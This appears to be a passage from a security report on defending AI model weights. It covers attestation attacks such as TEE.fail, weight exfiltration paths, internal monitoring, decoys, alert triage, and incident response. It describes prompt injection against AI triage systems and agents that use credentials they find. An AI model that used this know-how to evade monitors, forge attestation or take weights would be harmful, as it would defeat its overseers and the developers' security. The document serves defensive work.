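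Administrators have no privileged access to the data. The nodes have no remote shell, no debugging mode and no general-purpose logging, and they send out only predefined, audited logs and measurements. An attacker who steals an administrator's password therefore cannot use it to get into a node. An intruder already on one node also cannot wait for an administrator to log in and then steal the credentials for the other nodes, as intruders often do on ordinary servers.

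An attacker also cannot steer a chosen person's requests to a captured node. Each request carries a single-use credential that does not identify the user, and a relay run by another company hides the device's internet address. Apple's load balancer then picks a small group of nodes without receiving any information that identifies the user, and the device encrypts the request for only those nodes. If there were 1,000 nodes and each request were encrypted for ten of them, one captured node could decrypt about 1 per cent of requests.

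Finally, Apple records the measurements of all the software in a public log that it cannot rewrite without detection, and devices send requests only to nodes whose software is in the log. A node therefore stops receiving requests if an intruder installs altered software on it. Apple also publishes the software for researchers to examine, but it may do so up to 90 days after logging it, so a device may accept a version that no outsider has inspected yet.

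These properties do not protect weights equally well. Having no administrator access and blocking unapproved code help just as much against someone trying to steal weights. Spreading requests across many nodes does not help, because every group of machines that serves a model needs a full copy of its weights. A captured node may therefore hold the whole model even if it can decrypt only 1 per cent of requests.

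Public inspection has already found a serious flaw. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes how a researcher at the security company used Apple's public research tools to find a weakness in the software that sets up nodes. Apple paid $150,000 for the discovery. According to MITRE's official record of the flaw, *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), it could have leaked sensitive information to an attacker with a privileged position on the network, and Apple has fixed it. Nodes with this flaw would have passed attestation because they were running exactly the software Apple had approved.

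In June 2026 Apple began extending Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, where it runs on NVIDIA accelerators and Intel processors. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the company does not rely on confidential computing alone. It requires that outsiders be able to inspect all the software on these servers, including the host's. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, report that Google and Apple engineered open-source host software for this purpose. Apple also keeps a ledger of every Google machine in the service. Attestation of components that could leak users' data must rely on hardware from at least two independent vendors. A separate confidential virtual machine, which handles no outside input, holds the keys.

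The extended system started with only some of these protections. MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) reported at the announcement that the system was not fully implemented, and Apple said it would add the rest during a summer preview.

### A $1,000 attack on attestation

Apple had good reason not to rely on confidential computing alone. In October 2025, researchers announced TEE.fail, an attack that reads data as it travels between a server's processor and its memory. They used it to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD machines and to defeat the protection on NVIDIA accelerators (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, *TEE.fail*). Two similar attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, had appeared weeks earlier against machines with DDR4, an older type of memory (The Hacker News, 2025). TEE.fail works on DDR5, the type in current servers.

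The attacker needs physical access to a server and control of its operating system. The researchers used tweezers, a simple soldering iron and second-hand parts to build a device that fits between the memory module and its socket. The equipment cost less than $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for a similar set-up. The device could monitor only one of the server's memory channels, so they altered the operating system to place the data they wanted on that channel.

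The memory the researchers read was encrypted, but the encryption was deterministic, so the same data at the same address always encrypted to the same result. When a program signs something, it may first fill a table with precomputed values and then look some of them up in an order that depends on the secret key. The researchers recorded the encrypted form of each entry, watched which entries the program read, and worked out the key without decrypting anything. Intel's earlier chips used stronger encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, while the server chips protect up to a terabyte.

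On Intel machines, the researchers extracted the key used to certify attestations. They could then sign false statements about any machine, even though the one they had attacked was fully updated and officially trusted. They also passed off an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran programs on an unprotected accelerator while making it appear protected. On AMD machines, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine.

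Forged attestation is a greater threat to model weights than a single tapped server. If a key service trusts any genuine Intel machine, a thief can buy one, extract its attestation key at home, and use it to request the key that decrypts the weights over the network, without entering the developer's data centre. Chuang and colleagues recommend that services accept only specific processors known to be in secure places, and Apple's hardware ledger can serve this purpose. A thief would then have to tamper with one of the listed machines.

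Intel and AMD consider physical attacks out of scope for their products, and SC Media reported that neither planned to issue mitigations. Intel told the researchers that no update could change how its existing chips encrypt memory. Both vendors do fix flaws that attackers can exploit through software. Google Cloud's *Release notes* list one such flaw in Intel's TDX firmware in February 2026 and another affecting AMD's SEV-SNP in April. A key service can refuse machines that lack these fixes, but TEE.fail worked on fully patched machines.

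Even the amateurs in RAND's lowest class of attackers can afford the equipment, so a developer's protection against this attack depends almost entirely on who has physical access to the servers. In a guarded building, the most likely attackers are technicians and people in the supply chain. A developer that rents servers must also trust the provider's staff, even though distrust of the provider is a common reason for using confidential computing.

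### Scrambling the accelerator's memory

Jain and colleagues built CloakLM for attackers who can access the accelerator's memory but don't control the host. Such an attacker could use a neighbouring customer's machine, another accelerator on the same fast network or a device that taps the server's internal wiring. Serving programs normally store weights in unbroken stretches of memory, in the order the model uses them, so someone who copies the raw memory can reconstruct the model. CloakLM loads the layers in a random order, scatters them across memory in 2-megabyte pieces and fills the link to the accelerator with dummy traffic, which slows down anyone copying data over it.

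The researchers tested it on models with 8 to 30 billion parameters:

| Measure | Without CloakLM | With CloakLM |
|---|---|---|
| Most that an attacker could reconstruct from copied memory in about eight hours | 11 gigabytes | Less than 64 megabytes |
| Time to copy 48 gigabytes over the link | About 45 seconds | More than 8 minutes |
| Delay in answering | Baseline | No measurable change |
| Extra time to load a model | None | About 1.1 seconds per gigabyte, plus about 1.5 seconds per accelerator for scattering |

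Scattering the pieces again while the model runs protects against an attacker who watches for a long time. Doing this about once every 1,000 steps had a negligible effect on speed, but doing it more often slowed the service down.

The 64-megabyte result depends on how the attacker works out the order of the pieces. That much memory holds 32 pieces, which can go in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ different orders, and the simulated attacker tried orders until the model gave a known correct answer. But the weights in each piece are unencrypted, and an attacker who could use them to work out which pieces belong together would need far fewer attempts. The researchers did not test such an attacker. They say they aim to make theft harder, not to guarantee secrecy.

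CloakLM also assumes that the host is trustworthy. An intruder on the host can read the map showing where each piece went, so the method does not address this section's main problem, a compromised host. It is useful as a low-overhead addition to confidential computing, which protects against the host but leaves the accelerator's memory unencrypted.

### Secure weight modules

A more ambitious proposal is to keep the weights permanently inside a sealed device. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes a secure weight module that would store a model and run it entirely inside a tamper-resistant case. The module would have no operating system, drivers or general-purpose instructions, and the host could do little more than submit a prompt and receive an answer.

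Inside the device, the weights would have their own memory, which could be written only once. Fixed wiring would connect this memory to a separate area for prompts and answers, but would give the weights no path into that area. An independent monitor would check that the chip performs only valid operations, and the case would erase the device's secrets if it detected tampering. Because the device would be much simpler than an ordinary accelerator, engineers might be able to prove some of its security properties mathematically.

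Banks already keep cryptographic keys in sealed modules, but those contain fairly simple circuits. A module for protecting model weights would need the computing power of a full AI accelerator, and Gekker and colleagues suggest aiming for a performance loss of under 10 per cent. They report estimates that tamper resistance against states would take 18 months to four years to develop, and they expect a complete module to be several years from production.

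Even a perfect module has to output answers, so it cannot prevent distillation, in which an attacker trains another model on those answers. Cryptographers spent decades showing that the operations of the modules banks use to protect keys do not reveal the keys, and nobody has done the equivalent for AI models. The proposal also mainly covers serving. Training changes the weights constantly, so write-once memory would not suit it, and a thief could still attack the training cluster.

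### Which attacker each measure stops

| Measure | Attackers it stops | Attackers it does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted storage | Someone with a stolen drive or backup | Anyone who obtains the key |
| Attestation before key release | An intruder running altered software | An intruder using a flaw in approved software, or a forger with an extracted attestation key |
| Confidential computing | A cloud administrator, or an intruder on the host | An intruder inside the virtual machine, or someone who can tap the server's memory |
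| Signed code on accelerators | An intruder who brings a program to copy the weights | An intruder who combines permitted operations, or who has the signing key |
| Two-person approval and split keys | One corrupt employee or one stolen account | Two people working together, or an intruder on a machine that already has the weights |
| CloakLM | A neighbour or wiretapper who copies raw memory and tries simple reconstruction | Anyone who controls the host |
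| Secure weight module (proposed) | An intruder on the host and, if the tamper resistance works, a state with physical access | Someone who trains an imitation on the answers |

A developer can already combine the measures in the first five rows, using current accelerators' partial support for signed code. Together they should stop most criminals and lone insiders. They can't be counted on to stop a state that can place a technician in the building, because no confidential-computing product covered here claims to withstand physical attack. Until sealed modules exist, protection against physical attack has to come from guards, locked racks and a list of known machines.

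The most common gap in the right-hand column can be exploited without physical access. An intruder who takes over the approved serving program controls software that has already passed attestation and holds a legitimate copy of the key, so the intruder can read the whole model. The developer then depends on the cap on outgoing data to slow the theft and on somebody noticing it in time.

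## Monitoring inside the perimeter

A cap on outgoing data gives a developer time to catch a thief, but only if somebody notices the theft. Organisations that monitor only their perimeter can miss everything an intruder does after logging in with a stolen password. NERC's *Internal Network Security Monitoring Feasibility Study Report* (2024), from the body that writes reliability standards for North America's power grid, compares monitoring inside the perimeter to guards watching cameras in the hallways of a secure building. The guards know what a normal day looks like and investigate anything unusual. The study assumes that the attacker is an insider or has already got past the perimeter.

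### Where to put sensors

| Place | What to record | Activity worth investigating |
|---|---|---|
| Identity service | Logins, new credentials, changes of permission | One account logs in from two countries within an hour |
| Control plane | New machines, newly approved software, changes to logging | A new machine receives permission to read the weights |
| Connections between compartments | Which machines communicate, when and how much, including refused attempts | A web server tries to reach checkpoint storage |
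| Hosts | Programs started, files changed, administrators' commands | A serving machine opens a command line |
| Accelerators | Jobs, the programs they load, hours of use | An accelerator is busy when nobody has scheduled a job |
| Storage | Every read of the weights, by job and volume | A job that needs one checkpoint reads twelve |
| Outgoing lines | Data sent by each machine to each destination | An enclave sends out more than its work produced |

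The first two rows matter most against an intruder who uses real accounts, because that intruder's activity on a host may not look like an attack. The NSA advises organisations to log the time, user and platform for every access request and attempt. Refused attempts are especially useful because, once engineers have an accurate map of normal traffic, legitimate programs rarely try a connection that nobody approved. A rule that blocks traffic between compartments can therefore also help detect intruders.

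Host sensors are programs that many devices cannot run. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which summarises a year of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reports that espionage groups deliberately target routers and remote-access devices, which typically lack such sensors. The groups use the devices' own diagnostic tools to read passwords passing through, and install a backdoor called BRICKSTORM that routinely survives a restart. Switches and server management controllers in a training cluster are similar blind spots, so the designer has to cover them with sensors on the surrounding network and copies of their administrative logs.

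Accelerators are harder still to monitor, because security software normally runs on the host's processor and cannot inspect calculations inside the accelerator. Confidential computing adds to the problem by hiding the serving program from the host's sensors as well as from an intruder on the host. The developer can still compare separate records. If the scheduler shows 64 accelerators in use for ten hours and the power meters show 80, somebody may be running a hidden job. A thief who copies weights through ordinary multiplications would not cause such a mismatch, so the developer also needs records of storage reads and outgoing data.

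The records become more useful when an analyst can combine them. For example, an engineer's account might log in at 2 a.m. and create a machine that then reads a checkpoint. Each step may be innocent, but the sequence is worth a call to the engineer. To find it, the developer needs accurate clocks and the same names for people, jobs and machines in every log. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues also varies monitoring by person, from periodic checks on staff in the lowest of its five tiers to intensive monitoring of those who use the most sensitive systems.

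### Logs that an intruder cannot alter

An intruder who controls a machine can delete or rewrite its logs, so each machine should immediately send its log entries to a separate collector that doesn't let the sender change them afterwards. The collector needs its own administrators and its own login service. Otherwise an intruder who takes over the company's identity service can log in to the collector and erase the evidence.

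The astronomer Cliff Stoll used a simple version of this in 1986 while tracking an intruder through Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory's computers. He attached printers to the incoming lines. The intruder had full control of the computer but could not detect the printers or erase the printouts.

Engineers can make tampering visible by chaining log entries. The collector computes a short fingerprint of each entry combined with the fingerprint of the entry before it, so changing an old entry changes every fingerprint after it. Anyone who has kept a recent fingerprint elsewhere can detect the change. The chain does not help if a compromised machine sends false entries. Entries from before the compromise remain trustworthy, but later ones need support from another source, such as a network sensor. The collector should also raise an alert when a machine stops sending entries, because switching off logging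 is an obvious first move for an attacker.

Sending logs out of an enclave can conflict with the cap on outgoing data. If the enclave records 10 million events a day at about a kilobyte each, it produces about 10 gigabytes of logs. A line limited to 1 megabit per second carries 10.8 gigabytes a day, so the logs would leave almost no room for anything else. A second, faster line for logs would let a thief disguise weights as log entries. It is safer to keep the full logs on a protected collector inside the enclave and send out only alerts and short summaries.

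Developers also need to keep logs for a long time. Kutscher reports that intruders using BRICKSTORM have stayed hidden for nearly 400 days, while many organisations delete logs after 90. By the time such an organisation finds the intruder, it has no record of the initial break-in. At 10 gigabytes a day, 400 days of logs take up 4 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. A large cluster may produce many times more, but the logs most worth keeping, which record logins, permissions and reads of the weights, are a small part of the total.

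### Decoy credentials and files

A decoy is something that no legitimate user has any reason to touch. An engineer might leave an administrator's key that looks valid in a configuration file, after setting the identity service to refuse the key and raise an alert if anyone tries it. Other decoys are files with tempting names and machines that do no real work. Encrypted weights look like random numbers, so a fake encrypted checkpoint takes up only disk space, and a thief might spend weeks sending it out over a connection with capped bandwidth.

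Decoys work because intruders have to explore. Suppose an intruder finds 20 keys, five of them decoys, and tries three at random. The chance of hitting at least one decoy is 60 per cent. The designer should put decoys along the routes an intruder would take, such as on ordinary laptops and build machines, and not only next to the weights. An alert on a laptop comes while the intruder still has most of the work to do.

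In the Tularosa Study, by Kimberly Ferguson-Walter and colleagues, more than 130 professionals who are paid to attack systems with permission tried to break into a test network. Decoys affected the attackers' behaviour most when the researchers also told them that the network contained deception. A developer may therefore gain by announcing that it uses decoys while telling very few people where they are.

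An intruder who already knows the way to the weights and holds a valid credential will not touch a decoy, and neither will an employee who helped plant the decoys. Backup programs and search tools may open decoy files innocently, so engineers have to exclude them. AI agents cause a similar problem because they may read every file they can reach when looking for information. An agent that uses a key it found is worth an alert even if nobody has attacked the agent.

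### Ten thousand false alerts a day

Suppose a developer records 10 million events a day and an intruder causes ten of them. A detector that catches 99 per cent of malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of innocent ones would raise about ten true alerts and 10,000 false ones. If an analyst spends five minutes on each, reviewing a day's alerts takes more than 800 hours, or about 100 people working full-time.

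When innocent events outnumber malicious ones by a million to one, even a detector with a small error rate produces far more false alerts than real ones. Overlooking this imbalance is called the base-rate fallacy. In 2000 the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson used this reasoning to show that the false-alarm rate is usually the limiting factor in intrusion detection.

One remedy is to raise an alert only when two different detectors flag the same event. If each detector wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of events, and their false alarms are independent, both will wrongly flag one event in a million.

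| Rule for raising an alert | True alerts per day | False alerts per day |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 10 | 10,000 |
| Two detectors with independent errors | 10 | 10 |
| Two detectors, where the second repeats a tenth of the first one's false alarms | 10 | 1,000 |
| Two detectors with identical errors | 10 | 10,000 |
| One strict detector that catches half of malicious events and wrongly flags one innocent event in a million | 5 | 10 |

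Independence is hard to achieve, for the same reason that layers of defence tend to fail together. An engineer who fixes an outage at 3 a.m. from a hotel will log in at an odd time, from a new place, and read more data than usual, so detectors for strange logins and unusual reads will both flag this engineer. In the third row of the table, this overlap produces 100 times as many false alerts as the calculation that assumes independence predicts. A developer can measure the overlap by running both detectors on a month of ordinary records and counting how often they are wrong together. It helps to pair signals with different innocent explanations, such as a failed attestation and a rise in outgoing data.

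Requiring two signals also helps the intruder, who has to evade only one of the detectors. If one detector catches only 20 per cent of a certain kind of attack, the pair can't catch more than 20 per cent. Some events should therefore raise an alert on their own, including any use of a decoy and any attempt to turn off logging.

The strict detector in the last row may be a better choice than it looks, because a defender can catch the intruder without catching every event. If the detector has an even chance of catching each of the intruder's ten daily events, and the chances are independent, it misses all ten only once in 1,024 days on average. The weakness is again the assumption of independence, because a detector that can't detect any part of the intruder's method will miss every event, however many there are.

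### AI triage

Triage means sorting alerts into those that need a person and those that do not. Security companies such as CrowdStrike already do this on a very large scale. *Artificial Intelligence Is the Weapon and the Target, CrowdStrike Report Finds* (Security Management, 2026) reports that the company's threat hunters identify more than 14 million leads a day, too many for people to read one by one, and send customers about 36,000 notifications a year. That is roughly one notification for every 140,000 leads. The ratio shows how much the company filters out, but not how many of the discarded leads were real attacks.

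AI can help analysts as well as replace them. In a randomised trial that Microsoft published in early 2024, experienced analysts were 22 per cent faster and 7 per cent more accurate with its AI assistant. Microsoft sells the assistant, and models have improved greatly since then. The trial tested AI as an aid to analysts, which is safer than letting it close alerts alone.

Suppose an AI system receives the 10,010 alerts from the single detector above. It closes 99 per cent of the false ones and mistakenly closes 5 per cent of the true ones. Analysts are left with about 100 false alerts and nine or ten true ones, which a small team can handle in a day, but the system closes a true alert about every two days.

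An analyst who reviewed 100 randomly chosen closed alerts each day would find a wrongly closed one only about once in 200 days. It is more effective to add simulated attacks to the queue and count how many the system closes. The tests have to cover many kinds of attack, because an average can hide a kind that the system closes every time.

An intruder can also attack the AI triage system directly, because it reads text that the intruder partly controls, such as file names and commands. The intruder can word this text to look like an authorised test. CrowdStrike (2026) reports in its *Global Threat Report* that attackers injected malicious prompts into AI tools at more than 90 organisations. Triage systems that use language models have the same weakness, although the tools attacked were not necessarily triage systems. A developer should not let an AI triage system close alerts about decoys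 or the logging system, or change the rules it works under.

AI also adds to the alerts. In its *Threat Hunting Report*, CrowdStrike (2026) found that AI agents generated 2.5 times as many leads as manual activity, which makes it harder to tell attacks from expected behaviour. The problem will be worse at an AI developer, where agents may work through the night, write their own scripts and open hundreds of files in a minute. A rule that flags unusual hours or high speed is almost useless there. A better approach is to give each agent its own identity, record the task it received, and look for actions that the task does not explain.

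### The time budget

An alert is useful only if the defenders can act on it before the intruder finishes. The security writer Winn Schwartau expresses this as P > D + R, where P is the time for which the protection holds, D the time to detect the attack and R the time to react. For a data centre it helps to split the reaction into a decision and the containment that follows:

Time the intruder needs > detection + decision + containment

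A thief who compresses a 2-terabyte model by a factor of 14 and sends it over a line limited to 10 megabits per second needs about 32 hours. Analysts who review the outgoing totals once a day may take 24 hours to notice. If it then takes six hours to reach a manager who can authorise a shutdown and four more to carry it out, the response takes 34 hours and the thief gets the model. An automatic alert within an hour would cut the response to 11 hours. If a standing rule also let the engineer on duty disconnect the enclave without asking, the response would take about five hours. Lowering the line's limit to 1 megabit per second would extend the transfer to about 13 days.

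Barriers give defenders time to respond only once an intruder has been detected. If an intruder spends three weeks getting through five barriers unnoticed and sets off the first alarm when the transfer begins, the barriers have gained the defenders no time. Designers of physical security therefore put sensors on the outside and the slowest obstacles behind them, an order that also suits a weight enclave.

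Published figures show how much attackers differ in speed. Breakout time is how long an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to another, and dwell time is how long the intruder goes unnoticed.

| Measure | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Median time before the first criminal group hands access to a second, 2025 | 22 seconds, down from more than 8 hours in 2022 | Kutscher |
| Criminals' breakout time, 2025 | 29 minutes on average, 27 seconds at the fastest | CrowdStrike |
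| From taking over an account to stealing data, one case reported in 2026 | Under 5 minutes | CrowdStrike |
| Median dwell time, all intrusions, 2025 | 14 days, up from 11 | Kutscher |
| Median dwell time, espionage, 2025 | 122 days | Kutscher |

No analyst can respond in 27 seconds, so against attackers this fast the developer has to rely on compartments that are already closed and on automatic steps that are easy to undo, such as suspending a login. Kutscher advises security teams to treat even routine malware alerts as urgent, since a second, more dangerous group may already have access. A team that gets 10,000 false alerts a day cannot follow that advice by hand.

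Defenders have much more time to catch spies, but many victims do not use it. Only 52 per cent of the organisations in Mandiant's 2025 investigations found the first evidence themselves, up from 43 per cent the year before. The true dwell times are probably longer than the table suggests, because it covers only intrusions that somebody eventually found. The figures also come from companies that sell detection and from the customers who called them in, so they do not represent a random sample of victims.

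### Volt Typhoon in Littleton

In February 2023, Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to China, broke into the network of the municipal electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, a town of about 10,000 people. China denies involvement. According to CBS News' *China's capacity to hack the U.S. is growing, former NSA head says*, the intruders came in through a weakness in a firewall, used stolen credentials to pose as an employee, and installed no malware. A program that looks for malicious files would therefore have found nothing.

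The utility learned of the intrusion from the FBI. According to the American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, a man who said he was from the FBI called the general manager, Nick Lawler, on a Friday in November 2023. He told Lawler that the utility was one of about 200 victims and asked him to click on a link. Lawler suspected a scam and called the local FBI office, but that call did not fully convince him either. Federal agents arrived on Monday.

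By then the intruders had been inside for more than nine months. They had looked for operating procedures and data on the layout of the grid. An expert from the industrial security company Dragos told The Record that the layout data would help an attacker choose where to strike (*Volt Typhoon hackers were in Massachusetts utility's systems for 10 months*).

The utility had begun installing Dragos's network sensors before the call. Lawler recalled them running for a month or two, while CyberInsider's *Chinese state hackers maintained year-long access to U.S. electric utility network* dates them to August and adds that Dragos's threat-hunting service was not yet fully connected. On either account, the intruders were on the network with the sensors for weeks without anybody at the utility noticing, so a utility that installs sensors also needs someone to watch their output.

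The recording was still valuable. Dragos (2025) says its analysts used the sensors to confirm that the intruders were moving between machines with ordinary file-sharing and remote-desktop tools, close to the equipment that runs the grid. Lawler finally believed the threat was real because the logs showed where the intruders had been and when. Federal investigators then asked to keep watching, which left the network exposed for about another month. Dragos's account promotes its own product, but Lawler also credits the sensors.

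Accounts differ on what protected the control equipment. MITRE's *Security Tech That Can Make a Difference During an Attack*, a summary of an article in *Dark Reading*, credits the division of the network. Lawler, however, described a flat network in which an administrator's credentials gave access to everything, and Dragos found office and control traffic mixed. Their accounts are more direct, and the utility later rebuilt the network to separate its parts. The utility may simply have been lucky that the intruders wanted information and continued access, not an immediate blackout.

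### The grid's monitoring standard

US rules for the power grid long concentrated on keeping intruders out. They treated vendors and staff with authorised access as trustworthy, which left a gap. In January 2023 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) told the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) to write a standard for monitoring inside the perimeter as well. FERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025) approved the new standard in June 2025.

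The standard requires utilities to monitor traffic inside the perimeter and to detect and evaluate any anomalies. They must also keep the data connected with those anomalies and protect it from unauthorised deletion or change. The standard covers the systems with the highest impact on the grid, and medium-impact systems that outside networks can reach.

FERC also ordered an extension to the systems that control electronic and physical access, such as login servers and badge systems outside the perimeter. An intruder who takes over one of these can enter as a trusted user. NERC reported three cybersecurity incidents involving the grid for 2024, and two were attempts on electronic access systems of this kind. FERC approved the extended version, CIP-015-2, on 10 August 2026. Dragos' *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2* (2026) gives the schedule:

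| From 1 October | Systems that must have monitoring |
|---|---|
| 2028 | High-impact and connected medium-impact systems at control centres |
| 2029 | Access-control and supporting systems for those control centres |
| 2030 | The remaining connected medium-impact systems, for example at substations and power stations |
| 2031 | Access-control and supporting systems for those sites |

No one who commented on the original standard opposed it, but five trade associations objected to the extension. One of them, the American Public Power Association, had helped Littleton get its sensors. The associations warned of limited budgets, equipment and staff. They also expected that using separate tools inside and outside the perimeter would produce more false alarms and tire out the people who respond to them. They asked for a feasibility study first.

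FERC refused, saying that the associations had given no evidence that deployments would be costly and inefficient. It estimated that paperwork for the original standard would cost 400 utilities a total of $11.6 million a year for three years, or about $29,000 a year each. The estimate leaves out sensors and analysts, which are likely to cost much more and which neither side priced. FERC answered the concern about false alarms by saying that utilities can set their own thresholds, which is true, but a higher threshold also lets more attacks through. The industry seems to have accepted the extension in the end, since IESO's *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard* (2026) reports 87 per cent approval in a ballot in early 2026.

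The associations also argued that systems used only for monitoring carry less risk and need less protection. FERC disagreed, because an intruder who reads a monitoring system can learn how the network controls access. An AI developer's log collector warrants the same caution because it holds detailed records of who can reach the weights.

The standard is evidence that regulators and most of the industry consider such monitoring necessary. It is not yet evidence of how many intrusions the monitoring catches, because enforcement starts in 2028. The standard would not have covered Littleton, because the town's utility is not part of the bulk electric system, the high-voltage network to which NERC's standards apply.

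Monitoring may also be easier on a power grid than at an AI developer. Control equipment tends to exchange the same few kinds of message every day, so a new connection stands out. A weight enclave that runs only signed code is almost as predictable, so the grid's approach should work well there. On the wider research network, people and agents start new experiments every hour, so normal activity has no stable pattern, and the developer has to rely more on decoys, refused connections and the volume of outgoing data.

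## Containing an intrusion and rebuilding

Once a developer notices an intruder, its staff have to stop the damage, remove the intruder and restore systems they can trust. Working in the wrong order can make matters worse. If engineers switch a machine off before copying its memory, they lose the evidence stored there. If they reinstall it before replacing stolen passwords, the intruder can log back in. A written plan prevents some of these mistakes, and the experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked incident response plans third for cost-effectiveness among AI security priorities.

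### Authority to disconnect

An engineer who sees an alert may hesitate to stop a training run that costs tens of thousands of dollars an hour. *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), makes one incident commander accountable for taking a model offline. An AI engineer carries out the decision, and the legal team advises.

That arrangement works for withdrawing a model that customers depend on, but it is too slow when weights are already leaking. The engineer on duty should be able to cut an enclave's outgoing link, suspend an account or pause a run without asking permission, and leave the commander to decide how long the stoppage lasts. The US standards agency NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) advises organisations to set criteria for such steps beforehand.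 It also suggests automating some of them, such as moving an infected machine to an isolated network.

In *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, published by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas give an unusually exact timeline of the company's response to an intruder. An automated alert reached the security team at 16:00 on 23 November, two minutes after the intruder had added a stolen account to an administrators' group. The team disabled the account at 16:35 and declared an incident at 17:43. If staff had waited for the declaration, the intruder would have kept administrator rights for another 68 minutes. Disabling the account did not shut out the intruder, who had installed a remote-control program on 22 November and was last active at 10:44 on 24 November, about an hour before the team removed the program.

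### Cutting off a compartment and keeping the evidence

Engineers should cut all of a compartment's network connections, including those to the management network and any backup lines, at a switch or cable outside the compartment that the intruder doesn't control. They should normally leave the machines running, because switching them off erases memory that may hold the intruder's programs, keys and open connections. If the intruder is destroying data, however, switching the machines off may save what remains.

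CoSAI recommends making forensic copies, including copies of model weights, before containment. But if a theft may be under way, a developer should cut the network link first, because this leaves memory and disks intact, and copying terabytes beforehand would give the thief more time. The forensic copy should stay inside the enclave.

NIST says responders should record what they do and protect those records. A paper logbook is acceptable. Responders also need a way to communicate outside the compromised network. The intruder who breached Cloudflare, for example, read internal tickets about replacing secrets and about the company's response to an earlier breach.

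Some teams let an intruder carry on for a while to learn more. NIST warns that this can be dangerous, because the intruder may gain more access in the meantime. But acting too early is also risky, since an intruder who loses one of five ways in will start using the others. CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise*, written in 2021 for US agencies, therefore tells them to map the whole intrusion before they start removing it. For an AI developer, the choice depends on where the intruder is. Stolen weights can't be recalled, so if the intruder is in an enclave that holds them, the developer should cut its outgoing link immediately, even if that alerts the intruder. If the intruder has reached only the office network, a few days of quiet investigation may be worthwhile.

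### Which credentials to replace first

CISA tells agencies to disconnect the whole network from the internet before replacing anything. Otherwise, the intruder may capture the new passwords as staff set them. CISA also tells agencies to expect three to five days offline.

The first credential to replace is the one that can produce others. In many Microsoft networks, this is the key of an account called krbtgt, which protects the tickets that prove who a user is. Anyone who has stolen the key can forge a ticket for any user, even after every user has changed their password. CISA requires two resets because the system still accepts the previous key after the first. The second reset has to wait until the first has reached every server.

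The same reasoning gives an AI developer this order:

1. the identity service's own keys and its administrators' accounts
2. the control plane's administrator accounts, and the keys that sign approved software
3. the keys that encrypt the weights
4. the credentials of services and training jobs
5. staff accounts, network devices and accounts with outside suppliers

Changing the encryption key protects only copies made after the change, because a thief who already has an encrypted copy and the old key can still read the model.

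The replacement also has to be complete. Cloudflare's intruder got in with credentials stolen a month earlier from Okta, a company that manages logins for others. Cloudflare had tried to replace all the stolen credentials but missed four out of thousands because staff wrongly believed those four were unused. After the November intrusion, it replaced every production credential, more than 5,000 of them. A developer that replaces 99.9 per cent of 5,000 credentials still leaves five working, so it should delete any that seem unused rather than leave them in place.

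CISA's 2021 steps are specific to Microsoft's products. In July 2025 CISA released a free tool that matches findings from any investigation to countermeasures and helps defenders build their own plan.

### Clean, rebuild or replace

Under CISA's test, engineers should wipe a machine and reinstall everything if the intruder altered it, but they may be able to keep it as it is if the intruder only read data and left no sign of a change. An intruder with administrator rights could have hidden those signs, so a cautious developer would rebuild those machines too. OpenAI and Hugging Face both had to rebuild after the July 2026 intrusion. Rebuilding is easier in a training cluster than in an office because thousands of machines run the same software. The copy used for reinstallation must come from somewhere the intruder could not reach, or reinstalling will spread the malicious code.

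Reinstalling a machine does not remove malicious code from its firmware, the built-in software of network cards, management controllers and accelerators. Engineers can compare the firmware with the manufacturer's published fingerprints and load a clean version. NIST says organisations may need to replace the hardware after a highly sophisticated intrusion. Cloudflare replaced the hardware at a data centre in São Paulo that had not yet opened, although the intruder had failed to get in and the manufacturers found nothing wrong.

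Few developers could afford to replace every device in a cluster. At $30,000 each, 20,000 accelerators would cost $600 million. A more realistic rule is to reload the firmware everywhere, require every machine to pass attestation, and replace only the devices that fail or that the intruder is known to have controlled.

### Deciding that the intruder has gone

No test can prove an intruder has gone, so NIST has organisations declare recovery complete once they meet set criteria. CISA's guidance supplies some of these criteria. Staff confirm they have completed every step on every machine, and keep unfinished machines disconnected. Senior managers hear what risk remains and decide whether they are confident enough to reconnect. The organisation then keeps monitoring at a higher level for weeks. Cloudflare hired CrowdStrike to search independently, and CrowdStrike found nothing that Cloudflare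 had missed.

A period without suspicious traffic is weak evidence that an intruder has gone. Suppose a hidden program contacts the intruder at random, once every 30 days on average, and monitoring would catch every contact. The chance of detecting nothing for 30 days is still 37 per cent, and it falls to 5 per cent only after 90 days. If monitoring catches only half of the contacts, reaching 5 per cent takes 180 days. The developer should therefore base its decision to reconnect mainly on how thoroughly it has rebuilt its machines and replaced its credentials.

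### Checking code, data and weights

A clean cluster is of little use if it resumes training from a sabotaged checkpoint. Engineers can check training code by comparing it with a history stored elsewhere and reviewing every change made since the intrusion began. They can check data by comparing each file with a fingerprint recorded when it left the staging area, although this will not detect data poisoned before then.

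Fingerprints also reveal whether anyone changed a checkpoint after the cluster saved it. *BadEngram* (2026) describes a signed list with a fingerprint for every file in a model. In a test on a full production model, the check accepted the genuine version and rejected one with six altered tables of weights. A processor fingerprinting 2 gigabytes a second would need about 17 minutes for a 2-terabyte model, and several processors can share the work. The check does not detect a file that was already malicious when somebody signed the list, a compromised signing system, or a change made after loading.

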